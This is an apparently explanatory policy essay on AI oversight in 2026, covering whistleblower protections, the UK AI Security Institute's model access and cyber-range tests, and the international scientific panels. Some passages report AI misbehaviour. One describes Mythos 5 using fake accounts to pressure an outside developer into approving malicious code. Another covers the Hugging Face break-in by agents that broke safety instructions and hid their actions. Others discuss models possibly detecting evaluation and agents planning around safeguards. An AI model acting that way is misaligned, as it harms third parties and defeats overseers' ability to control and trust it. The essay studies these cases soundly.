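| Who has protection? | Frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Employees and independent contractors |
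| For reporting what? | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security gaps that could let someone steal AI technology |
| To whom? | The state's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager or internal investigator |

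SB 53 bans contracts that would prevent these reports, as well as retaliation against the people who make them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform directors about the reports at least quarterly. SB 53 separately requires developers to report certain incidents to the state.

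SB 53 defines a covered employee narrowly. An engineer on a product team who came across a danger would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected law-breaking. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for danger, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

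An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. If someone on the team had wanted to tell California's attorney general about the agent's improvised message board, these limits would have mattered. Even if the person's job met the definition, they would have been protected only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the behaviour posed a danger on SB 53's scale or that OpenAI had broken the law. A single agent's message board would have been weak evidence of either. The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths, but it would still require a "substantial and specific" danger, and the European directive requires a suspected breach.

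All three therefore protect people best once the danger is fairly clear. An early-warning system also needs people to report the ambiguous signs that come earlier. Confidential reporting programs in aviation accept reports of minor errors and near misses for this reason, and AI companies could do the same internally without waiting for a new law.

SB 53 also limits who can receive a protected report. It does not protect an employee who takes a concern to a journalist, or to an embedded evaluator such as Apollo unless the evaluator also has one of the official roles in the table. Developers could close the gap for evaluators by stating in their evaluation agreements that employees may discuss risks with the evaluator without penalty.

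### Keeping secrets while reporting dangers

Developers have legitimate secrets, and some are dangerous if misused. An employee who published a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) to prove that it was unsafe could do more harm than the original problem. Making confidential research public would also help a developer's rivals.

Sending reports to officials who must keep them confidential removes most of this risk. A 2016 federal trade-secrets law already protects people who confidentially disclose a trade secret to the government or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of law. It doesn't cover reports of dangers that involve no breach, which is the gap the right-to-warn signatories complained about. Extending the same protection to confidential reports of serious danger would close the gap without allowing employees to publish whatever they liked.

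The harder case is when an official receives a warning and does nothing. The European directive allows employees to go public if the authorities have not acted appropriately within three months, or six in some cases. They can do so sooner if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or have little chance of success. This resembles the right-to-warn letter's most controversial request, but adds deadlines and conditions that a court can check. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill has a comparable provision.

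Some insiders will be mistaken or bear a grudge. SB 53 protects insiders who have reasonable cause to believe what they report, which covers honest mistakes but not deliberate lies. This is sensible because few people would report a danger if they lost their protection whenever an investigation found nothing. The law also defines who is covered narrowly, so it is unlikely to produce very many reports. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the reports received, which should help show whether the law is attracting too many weak reports or hardly any reports.

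## The UK AI Security Institute and the American request to withhold models

A government that receives a warning from an insider needs people who can check whether it is true. Britain was the first country to build such a team for frontier models, the AI Security Institute. The state funds the institute and employs its staff, so no developer can reward it for a lenient result. But the institute still needs developers to give it access to their models, and in September 2026 the White House asked two developers to withhold theirs.

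### How the institute works

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the institute in November 2023, at the time of the first global summit on AI safety. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had started earlier that year with £100 million. In February 2025 ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on freedom of speech. The institute had tested for such dangers from the start, so its work changed less than the new name suggested, but a minister had been able to narrow its remit with an announcement.

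By 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with attracting top technical people despite paying less than companies do, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

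The institute is part of a government department and was not created by an Act of Parliament. The government said at the institute's launch that it was not a regulator. It cannot make a company hand over a model, fix a flaw or delay a release. Developers voluntarily let it test their models, in some cases under memoranda that are not legally binding.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that someone be able to observe what the overseen party does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration as strong on accountability because it can do all three, up to taking a product off the market. The British institute can observe a model when a developer allows it, but must leave the consequences to the developer or to ministers.

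Ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain and want good relations with Washington. A director who relies on a minister for next year's budget might hesitate to publish something that endangered either.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

The American government began controlling foreign access to frontier models some months earlier. In June it imposed temporary export restrictions that effectively barred foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

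On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. American organisations had vetted it, but the UK AI Security Institute had not. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute when releasing a model. OpenAI let the institute test its Astra model the same week.

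On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also claimed that the administration had the right to go first "because they're American companies".

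The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Although Britain needed American goodwill, Narayan was due to say in a speech the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations", and Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged on the record that the institute had no access. The evidence that the White House requested this comes from unnamed officials, but it almost certainly did, because an American official defended the request to Politico and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

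The companies' response is less clear. According to Politico, Anthropic appeared to have agreed, but it had withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and it declined to comment on its reasons. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get the models the two companies had released on 22 September. Kelly relied on Politico, and neither company confirmed the account. The American official also said that reviewing models first had been the policy for "every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra in early September, unless American agencies had already finished reviewing it.

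The Telegraph was the only original source for the reversal. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Better evidence came later, when the institute revealed that it had tested an unreleased OpenAI model from 10 to 13 November, which shows that OpenAI, at least, was sharing models again within about a month.

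Accounts of the reversal also differ. Butcher writes that the administration reinstated the institute's access, while the Reuters story says only that developers can share models without objection from the administration. If Reuters is right, the institute is in the same position as in August, and any company can still refuse to share its models.

### The test of December 2026

The unreleased model was GPT-6.2 Astra. On 1 December the institute reported how Astra and two older OpenAI models had performed on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

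In earlier simulations, the institute deliberately left a way in for models to find. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this simulation had no such route and had stronger defences. Each model had to gain control of the company's research systems without human help or any instructions beyond that goal. The results come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

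| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. De Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out for "a lot longer". No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

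Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them:

- OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do.
- The network had automated protection but no security team to notice an intruder and respond.
- One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates.
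- A setup error gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended.

The network was also small, with no real users and no cloud services, so it did not resemble most companies' systems. But the models might have done better with more money, better tools or a human guiding them. The institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the perfect scores. If all three had the same advantages, the setup error cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and its successors always succeeded. Twelve runs is also a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 78% on this network would still succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time.

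Non-profit evaluators could run a similar test, but a government institute can more easily turn the result into official advice. The NCSC, which had helped to design the network, responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. The test also gave outside support to OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It provides little evidence of whether the institute would challenge a developer, because OpenAI had already published that rating for GPT-6.2 Astra when it launched the model.

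XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in an earlier evaluation, both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models detected that they were being evaluated. The second explanation would be much more worrying, and a public body that can openly disagree with the developer helps keep the question open.

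During the same evaluation, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer with no connection to the test to approve malicious code. Companies' tests have gone wrong in this way too. Government testers evidently need good containment (measures that keep a model under test from reaching outside systems) as much as companies do.

### The network of national institutes

Other governments have set up similar bodies, often with British help. In November 2024 ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

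The network's joint tests have mostly been about testing methods. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to make things up. In the second, members gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. They found that the models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than others, and that AI graders did not always agree with human reviewers. The third, in 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. The participants were more interested in how their choice of method affected the results than in ranking the models.

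This is useful groundwork for a shared standard. If two institutes get different results because one allowed a model more attempts, neither government can rely on the other's findings. But the joint tests used models that the public could already obtain, so members never had to decide whether to let one another examine their companies' unreleased models.

The United States, which has most of the leading developers, was the network's first chair. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also told it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The American centre is therefore both a scientific partner of the other institutes and an advocate for the companies they test. It still works with the British institute, and the two jointly assessed Kimi K3, but that model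 is Chinese, so neither government had a domestic company to protect.

### Testing at home first, or together

The American request had a reasonable security argument. If a new model can find unknown weaknesses, the government will want to repair its own systems before more people learn what the model can do. Each additional tester also gives thieves another target, and testers often need a version without safeguards, which is the most dangerous version if stolen.

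Sharing models with Britain probably adds little to the risk of theft. A tester can use a model over a remote connection without holding its weights, and the companies are themselves an attractive target. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that the companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Britain is also one of America's closest intelligence partners.

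The argument from jurisdiction is that the American government has legal authority over these companies and can punish anyone there who leaks their secrets. This gives it a good claim to take part in testing, and perhaps to go first. It seems a weaker reason to keep an ally waiting indefinitely, because people can use an American model to attack a British hospital, and the British government would have to deal with the consequences.

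Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) describes a delay while American systems were made secure, not a permanent ban. But even a short delay can matter. The institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November, and OpenAI released it about a week later. If the institute had waited two weeks for an American review, it would have finished testing after the release. The wait might well be longer, because the American centre still has no permanent leader.

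Developers can fairly complain about duplication. Preparing a model for one government's testers takes staff time, and much of that time would be wasted if ten governments asked the same questions. Institutes could divide the work, with one specialising in cybersecurity and another in languages. Some repetition is still worth keeping. Auditors in Gujarat became more honest when they knew that someone else might repeat their measurements, and an institute could respond the same way if it knew that another might repeat its tests.

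States also need to trust the results. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports fears in Britain that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. A foreign minister would struggle to rely on an American assurance about an American product, particularly after officials reportedly told the American centre to pause its public reports.

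Countries without frontier developers have the most to lose if testing is left to national governments. They are exposed to the same models but have no domestic developer to examine and little influence over foreign ones. Jones recalls that when Anthropic announced the first Mythos model, Canada's finance minister said it deserved the attention of "all the finance ministers". Most of those ministers had no way to test it before release. Shared testing would give their governments some evidence that did not come from the developer or its home government. This benefit is also part of the case for a global body.

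The two approaches can be combined. The United States could have a fixed period, perhaps a week, to test a model and protect its own systems. Trusted partners would then get access unless the United States gave them a specific reason for further delay. Partners could immediately start tests that reveal little about new weaknesses, such as tests of whether the model deceives its users.

### Would a legal right of access help?

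In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named the institute's lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps in the UK's AI rules (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The government is struggling to agree on how far regulation should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

Parliament could require any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to let the institute test it first. That would deal with a developer that simply preferred not to cooperate. It would probably work best on companies with a lot to lose in Britain, such as Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

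Requiring developers to share models as a condition of selling them in Britain would not have solved the problem with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic initially offered that model only to American organisations. Nor would the requirement cover models that a developer uses only internally. And if American law forbade a company to share a model while British law required it, the company would almost certainly obey American law and stop selling the model in Britain. The European Union now has legal powers to evaluate models and a much larger market to bargain with, but it could face the same conflict.

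Requiring access by law might also make it worse. For the December test, OpenAI supplied an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. A law could require this too, but a company that resented the demand could send the model late, withhold technical help or argue over every request. California's experience with OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in suggests that governments do not always get more evidence by using legal powers than by asking.

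A statute still seems worthwhile as a minimum, provided ministers do not expect it to bind the American government. To do that, Britain would need an agreement with the American government that set deadlines and listed acceptable reasons for delay. The two countries' 2024 agreement to work together on testing was not legally binding and did not prevent the dispute.

Parliament has more control over the institute's independence at home. It could give the director a fixed term, guarantee several years' funding, and let the institute publish its findings without a minister's approval, except where publication would endanger security. These changes would not require a foreign company's cooperation, and they would make the institute's results more credible to the governments Britain wants to share them with.

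## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Most governments have no equivalent of Britain's institute, and few employ anyone who could judge the growing number of studies on frontier models. Two international groups of scientists review existing research for them and try to tell them which findings are solid and where experts disagree. The International AI Safety Report began in 2023 as a British project, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations body that first met in March 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

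### A report commissioned at Bletchley

At the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned a report on the state of the science and asked Bengio to lead it. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported the idea, but Britain alone set the procedures and gave Bengio, as chair, full editorial control, according to Pouget, Dennis and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024).

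Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, had representatives on it for the 2026 edition. The advisers give technical feedback on drafts but cannot veto any of the text. When the interim version came out in May 2024, Ireland's representative thought its general tone was "excessively negative". The report printed this as a brief dissent and left the text unchanged.

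The chair also assembles the writers, who come mainly from universities and research organisations. Company staff can advise and comment on drafts. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft helped review the 2025 edition, but the writers decided how to use their comments. Developers can therefore correct mistakes about their own models without controlling the conclusions. Bengio has a professional stake in the dispute over how dangerous current methods are, because he is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer forms of AI.

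Giving one person the final say sped up the report. The interim version appeared six months after the summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. A yearly report still proved too slow, so the writers published two short updates, one on new capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. At a discussion of the second edition, Bengio named the rapid rise of autonomous agents as a change since the first, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

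The arrangement also makes the report depend on the chair's reputation and on Britain's continued support. The AI Security Institute publishes the report, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. This means the same part of the British government tests models and publishes the best-known review of the evidence about them. The United States took part in the first edition but declined to back the second.

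### How the UN chose its panel

The United Nations took longer to set up its scientific panel. An advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed one in its 2024 report, and member states committed to it that September in the Global Digital Compact. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), calls for a yearly summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and for shorter thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. It also requires two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel's work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cannot cover military uses of AI.

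More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for candidates in the autumn of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then put forward 40 names. Expertise was the main criterion, but he also had to balance regions, disciplines and sexes, consider governments' nominations, and choose no more than two people of any nationality.

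In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations meeting record, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. At its first meeting on 3 March, the panel elected as co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

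The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected that the UN had gone far beyond its mandate and competence, as WTOP reported in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The Inquirer adds the objections that authoritarian governments might influence such international bodies and that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent" way.

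The charge of dictating is weak, because the panel has no power to set or enforce rules and may not even recommend a policy. The complaint about transparency is stronger. The UN published its criteria, but the Assembly received a finished list, and outsiders have little way to tell why these 40 people were chosen over more than 2,500 others. The United States was not alone in suspecting politics. Ukraine supported the panel in principle but was concerned about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

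Once appointed, members are fairly well protected. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government, so the US government could not withdraw the two Americans on the panel. The weakness is that all 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so a future Secretary-General and Assembly could replace the whole panel at once. Staggered terms would make that harder.

### Members' interests and the panel's donors

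Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. But the panel's first report contained no declarations by individual members and no explanation of how the panel handles conflicts. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, compare this with the practices of other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

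Four of the UN scientific panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Excluding them would deprive the panel of people who know how companies build AI systems. Their membership is defensible if readers can see who they are and which chapters they worked on, and if they stand aside when the panel discusses their employer.

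Funding raises a similar problem. The panel thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions. Tucker and his co-authors stress that this is not evidence of capture, but they would still prefer donations to go into a common pool, so that nobody could match one donor's money to one piece of work.

In late September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. Such ties do not show that anyone changed a finding, but the panel could have answered the story better if it had already published its members' interests.

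The critics also have institutional and financial ties. Virginia Dignum sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both ties.

### The climate panel and its line-by-line approval

People who design scientific panels for AI usually start from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments founded in 1988. It too does no research of its own. Scientists spend years writing a long report from published studies, with several rounds of outside review, and then condense it into a summary for policymakers. Representatives of 195 governments must approve that summary line by line.

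At the approval meeting, delegates go through the draft sentence by sentence, and any government can object. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapters attend and can reject changes that the evidence does not support. A sentence passes when nobody still objects to it.

The procedure makes it awkward for a government to dispute the summary later, because its own delegates agreed to every line. Pouget and his co-authors add that governments build the findings directly into national and international policy. The debate is also useful in itself, because the officials who take part often go on to negotiate treaties or write laws at home.

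A 1995 climate report shows what governments gain and lose by negotiating the wording of scientific findings. Scientists had drafted a sentence about an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. The large oil exporters Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted it at the approval meeting in Madrid, and after a long argument the delegates settled on "discernible". The new word was weaker, but the oil exporters had now accepted that humans were affecting the climate. Two years later, governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol to cut emissions.

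The loss is sometimes greater, as in Berlin in 2014, when governments cut figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary on reducing emissions because the groupings might have affected who had to pay. The figures remained only in the full report, which far fewer officials read. Pouget and colleagues also mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise.

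The whole cycle takes five to seven years. If scientists had begun such a report on AI when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they would probably still be working on it.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scientists? | The chair, whom Britain appointed | The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them | Governments and observer organisations nominate them, and elected scientists select from the nominees |
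| What can governments do to the text? | Comment through the experts they nominate | Nothing formally | Approve or block each line of the summary |
| Who has the last word? | The chair | The 40 members | Governments and scientists together on the summary |
| How long does a report take? | About a year, with shorter updates | About a year, with thematic briefs | Five to seven years |
| What does it cover? | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Climate change |

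Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the UN panel's administration, and more say over nominations. Richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence the panel. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules of procedure. In the IPCC, all the member governments jointly decide those rules.

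Tucker and his co-authors found it unclear whether governments could filter the UN panel's reports. On paper they can't, since the panel's FAQ states that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval, and the panel wrote in July that it had "full discretion" over the content. But the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat. Oweke says member states had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to that office alone. To limit the office's influence, the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance and to the United Nations University on administrative matters.

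This independence probably made some governments less willing to accept the panel. A government that can block a sentence has less to fear from joining, so the United States might have found an AI panel modelled on the IPCC easier to tolerate. But it could also have blocked any sentence that embarrassed an American company. Because most leading developers are in two rival countries, line-by-line approval would probably have removed much of the useful content from a report on frontier AI.

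### Earlier designs and the question of duplication

Proposals for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change were circulating before the Bletchley summit. In October 2023 a group that included Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt and Dario Amodei proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. The panel, run by scientists rather than diplomats, would regularly assess what AI could do, what the risks were and how soon they might arrive, and would leave policy to governments. Suleyman and Amodei each headed an AI company at the time, so the panel would have assessed their own companies' technology.

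Pouget and his co-authors thought that no single body could do everything governments wanted. Including every country makes a report slower and its purpose less clear. A narrow focus on advanced AI frustrates countries that worry more about missing its benefits. Relying on peer-reviewed studies keeps out the latest information, much of which belongs to companies. After a workshop in July 2024 they proposed dividing the work in two:

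- The UN would produce a broad report every few years, covering benefits as well as risks. Governments would be closely involved, much as they are in the IPCC, because bringing governments together is what the UN does best.
- A separate body of independent scientists would report every year on the risks of advanced AI only. Its host could be the network of national AI safety institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), or the International Science Council.

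The two would share some advisers and staff but stay separate enough for the scientists to work quickly. The study suggested that Britain might have to continue its own report until a new host was ready.

Governments adopted about half of this plan. Britain's report continued but did not move to a permanent international home. The UN created a panel of independent scientists who report every year, the arrangement the study had advised it to avoid. Pouget and his co-authors feared that scientists working alone under the UN might dilute the discussion of risk and still not win the political acceptance that government involvement brings. The American vote gives some support to their fear about political acceptance, but the panel's September brief on AI agents is hard to reconcile with their fear that the discussion of risk might be diluted.

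Independent scientists now produce two yearly reports on AI, with the same person in a leading role on both. The reports overlap heavily on the dangers of frontier models. The British-backed report concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems, while the UN panel also covers jobs, schools, farming, children's safety and human rights. The panel also has members from countries that rarely have a voice in this debate, such as Burkina Faso and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

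The overlap takes up the time of a small group of experts and can make the evidence look stronger than it is. When the UN panel wrote that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, it cited the 2026 edition of Bengio's other report. A minister who reads this conclusion in both reports might think each reached it independently, although the UN panel relied on the other report.

### What the UN panel found in July

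The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments in Geneva. Its members had prepared the report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reached much the same view of independent evaluation as many evaluators. Companies largely design the methods others use to judge their models. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they set those thresholds themselves and nobody outside verifies them. The panel contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders assess under common rules, and called the institutions that could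 do the same for AI "embryonic".

The panel also found that countries have no shared mechanism for managing AI risk and no comparable standards for evaluation, and that some have passed laws that contradict one another. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics. Few of them measure whether they work in practice, and some measure only inputs, such as money spent or people trained.

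Two of its points would change what a common standard should contain. One is that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, because a model that is harmless alone may be dangerous once it can act. The other is that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may miss local forms of misuse, such as scams that use East African mobile-money services. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A standard that called for tests only in English would miss such failures.

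Countries that lack the expertise to assess frontier models most need a panel of this kind, and they are the majority, including many rich countries. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI.

Because the panel may not prescribe policy, it did not say who should do the independent testing or pay for it. It called a UN-based platform for continuous dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". Governments may want to give that view a little less weight because it comes from a UN body.

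Much of the report's evidence on capabilities comes from developers or organisations close to them, a kind of evidence the report itself describes as weak. The panel could hardly have avoided this, since few others have the data, but it did not explain how it had corrected for the problem. Some of the figures were also soon out of date. The July report gave 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. By November, Anthropic was reporting 74% for its latest public model, although that model used software tools and the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

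In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the report's definition of AI, which describes systems that perceive, learn and act but leaves out the people who build them. He notes that the panel elsewhere identifies decisions about design and deployment as the main drivers of harm. The wording matters because legislators copy definitions. If a definition leaves out AI's makers, it may be hard to determine who is responsible under a law based on it.

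### Agreement and disagreement inside the panel

Resolution 79/325 set up the panel to serve governments that disagree about AI, and the panel says its task is to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Yet the July report presents a "broad consensus" and adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. It doesn't list the points members disputed. Tucker and colleagues call this a smoothed consensus and argue that 40 experts from different disciplines and regions ought to disagree.

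In May 2026 The Millennium Project (2026), a think tank that studies the future, published remarks it attributed to Bengio. According to these remarks, most panel members worried much more about current harms, inequality and the concentration of power than about hypothetical dangers, and he expected the panel's report to mention that AI systems can deceive people, but not that humans could plausibly lose control of them as a result.

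In the end, the July report connected deception with loss of control and warned that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking. The sceptics may have changed their minds, or they may have accepted the wording without being persuaded. Governments would benefit from knowing which, because the warning deserves more weight if it convinced people who had doubted it.

The remarks also complicate another criticism by Tucker and his co-authors, that the report gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk too much prominence because some of the panel's best-known members study them. One of those members seems to have felt outnumbered. Outsiders cannot settle the matter unless the panel publishes an account of how it ranked its topics.

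Earlier scientific assessments offer models for publishing disagreement. Bengio's first report printed the Irish dissent. The IPCC ties terms such as "likely" to defined probabilities, in this case at least 66%. Such numbers would often be too precise for AI, where experts cannot agree on a probability to within a factor of ten. The panel could still state how many members doubted a major finding and what evidence would change their minds.

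### A brief on AI agents within ten weeks

The Hugging Face break-in was an early test of whether the panel could respond to events. The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and 26 days after METR and OpenAI published their detailed accounts. World leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly that week, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September.

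The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The panel did no investigation of its own, which allowed it to work quickly but left it with the same gaps as METR. Its forty scientists could not establish from these documents how training had produced the agents' behaviour or whether the safeguards had worked.

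In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Agents that come to understand their safeguards may also be able to plan around them.

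The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It concluded only that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. That seems right, since the agents went unnoticed for days and were not trying to avoid shutdown permanently. The panel made no recommendations, but it described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar dangers, and observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

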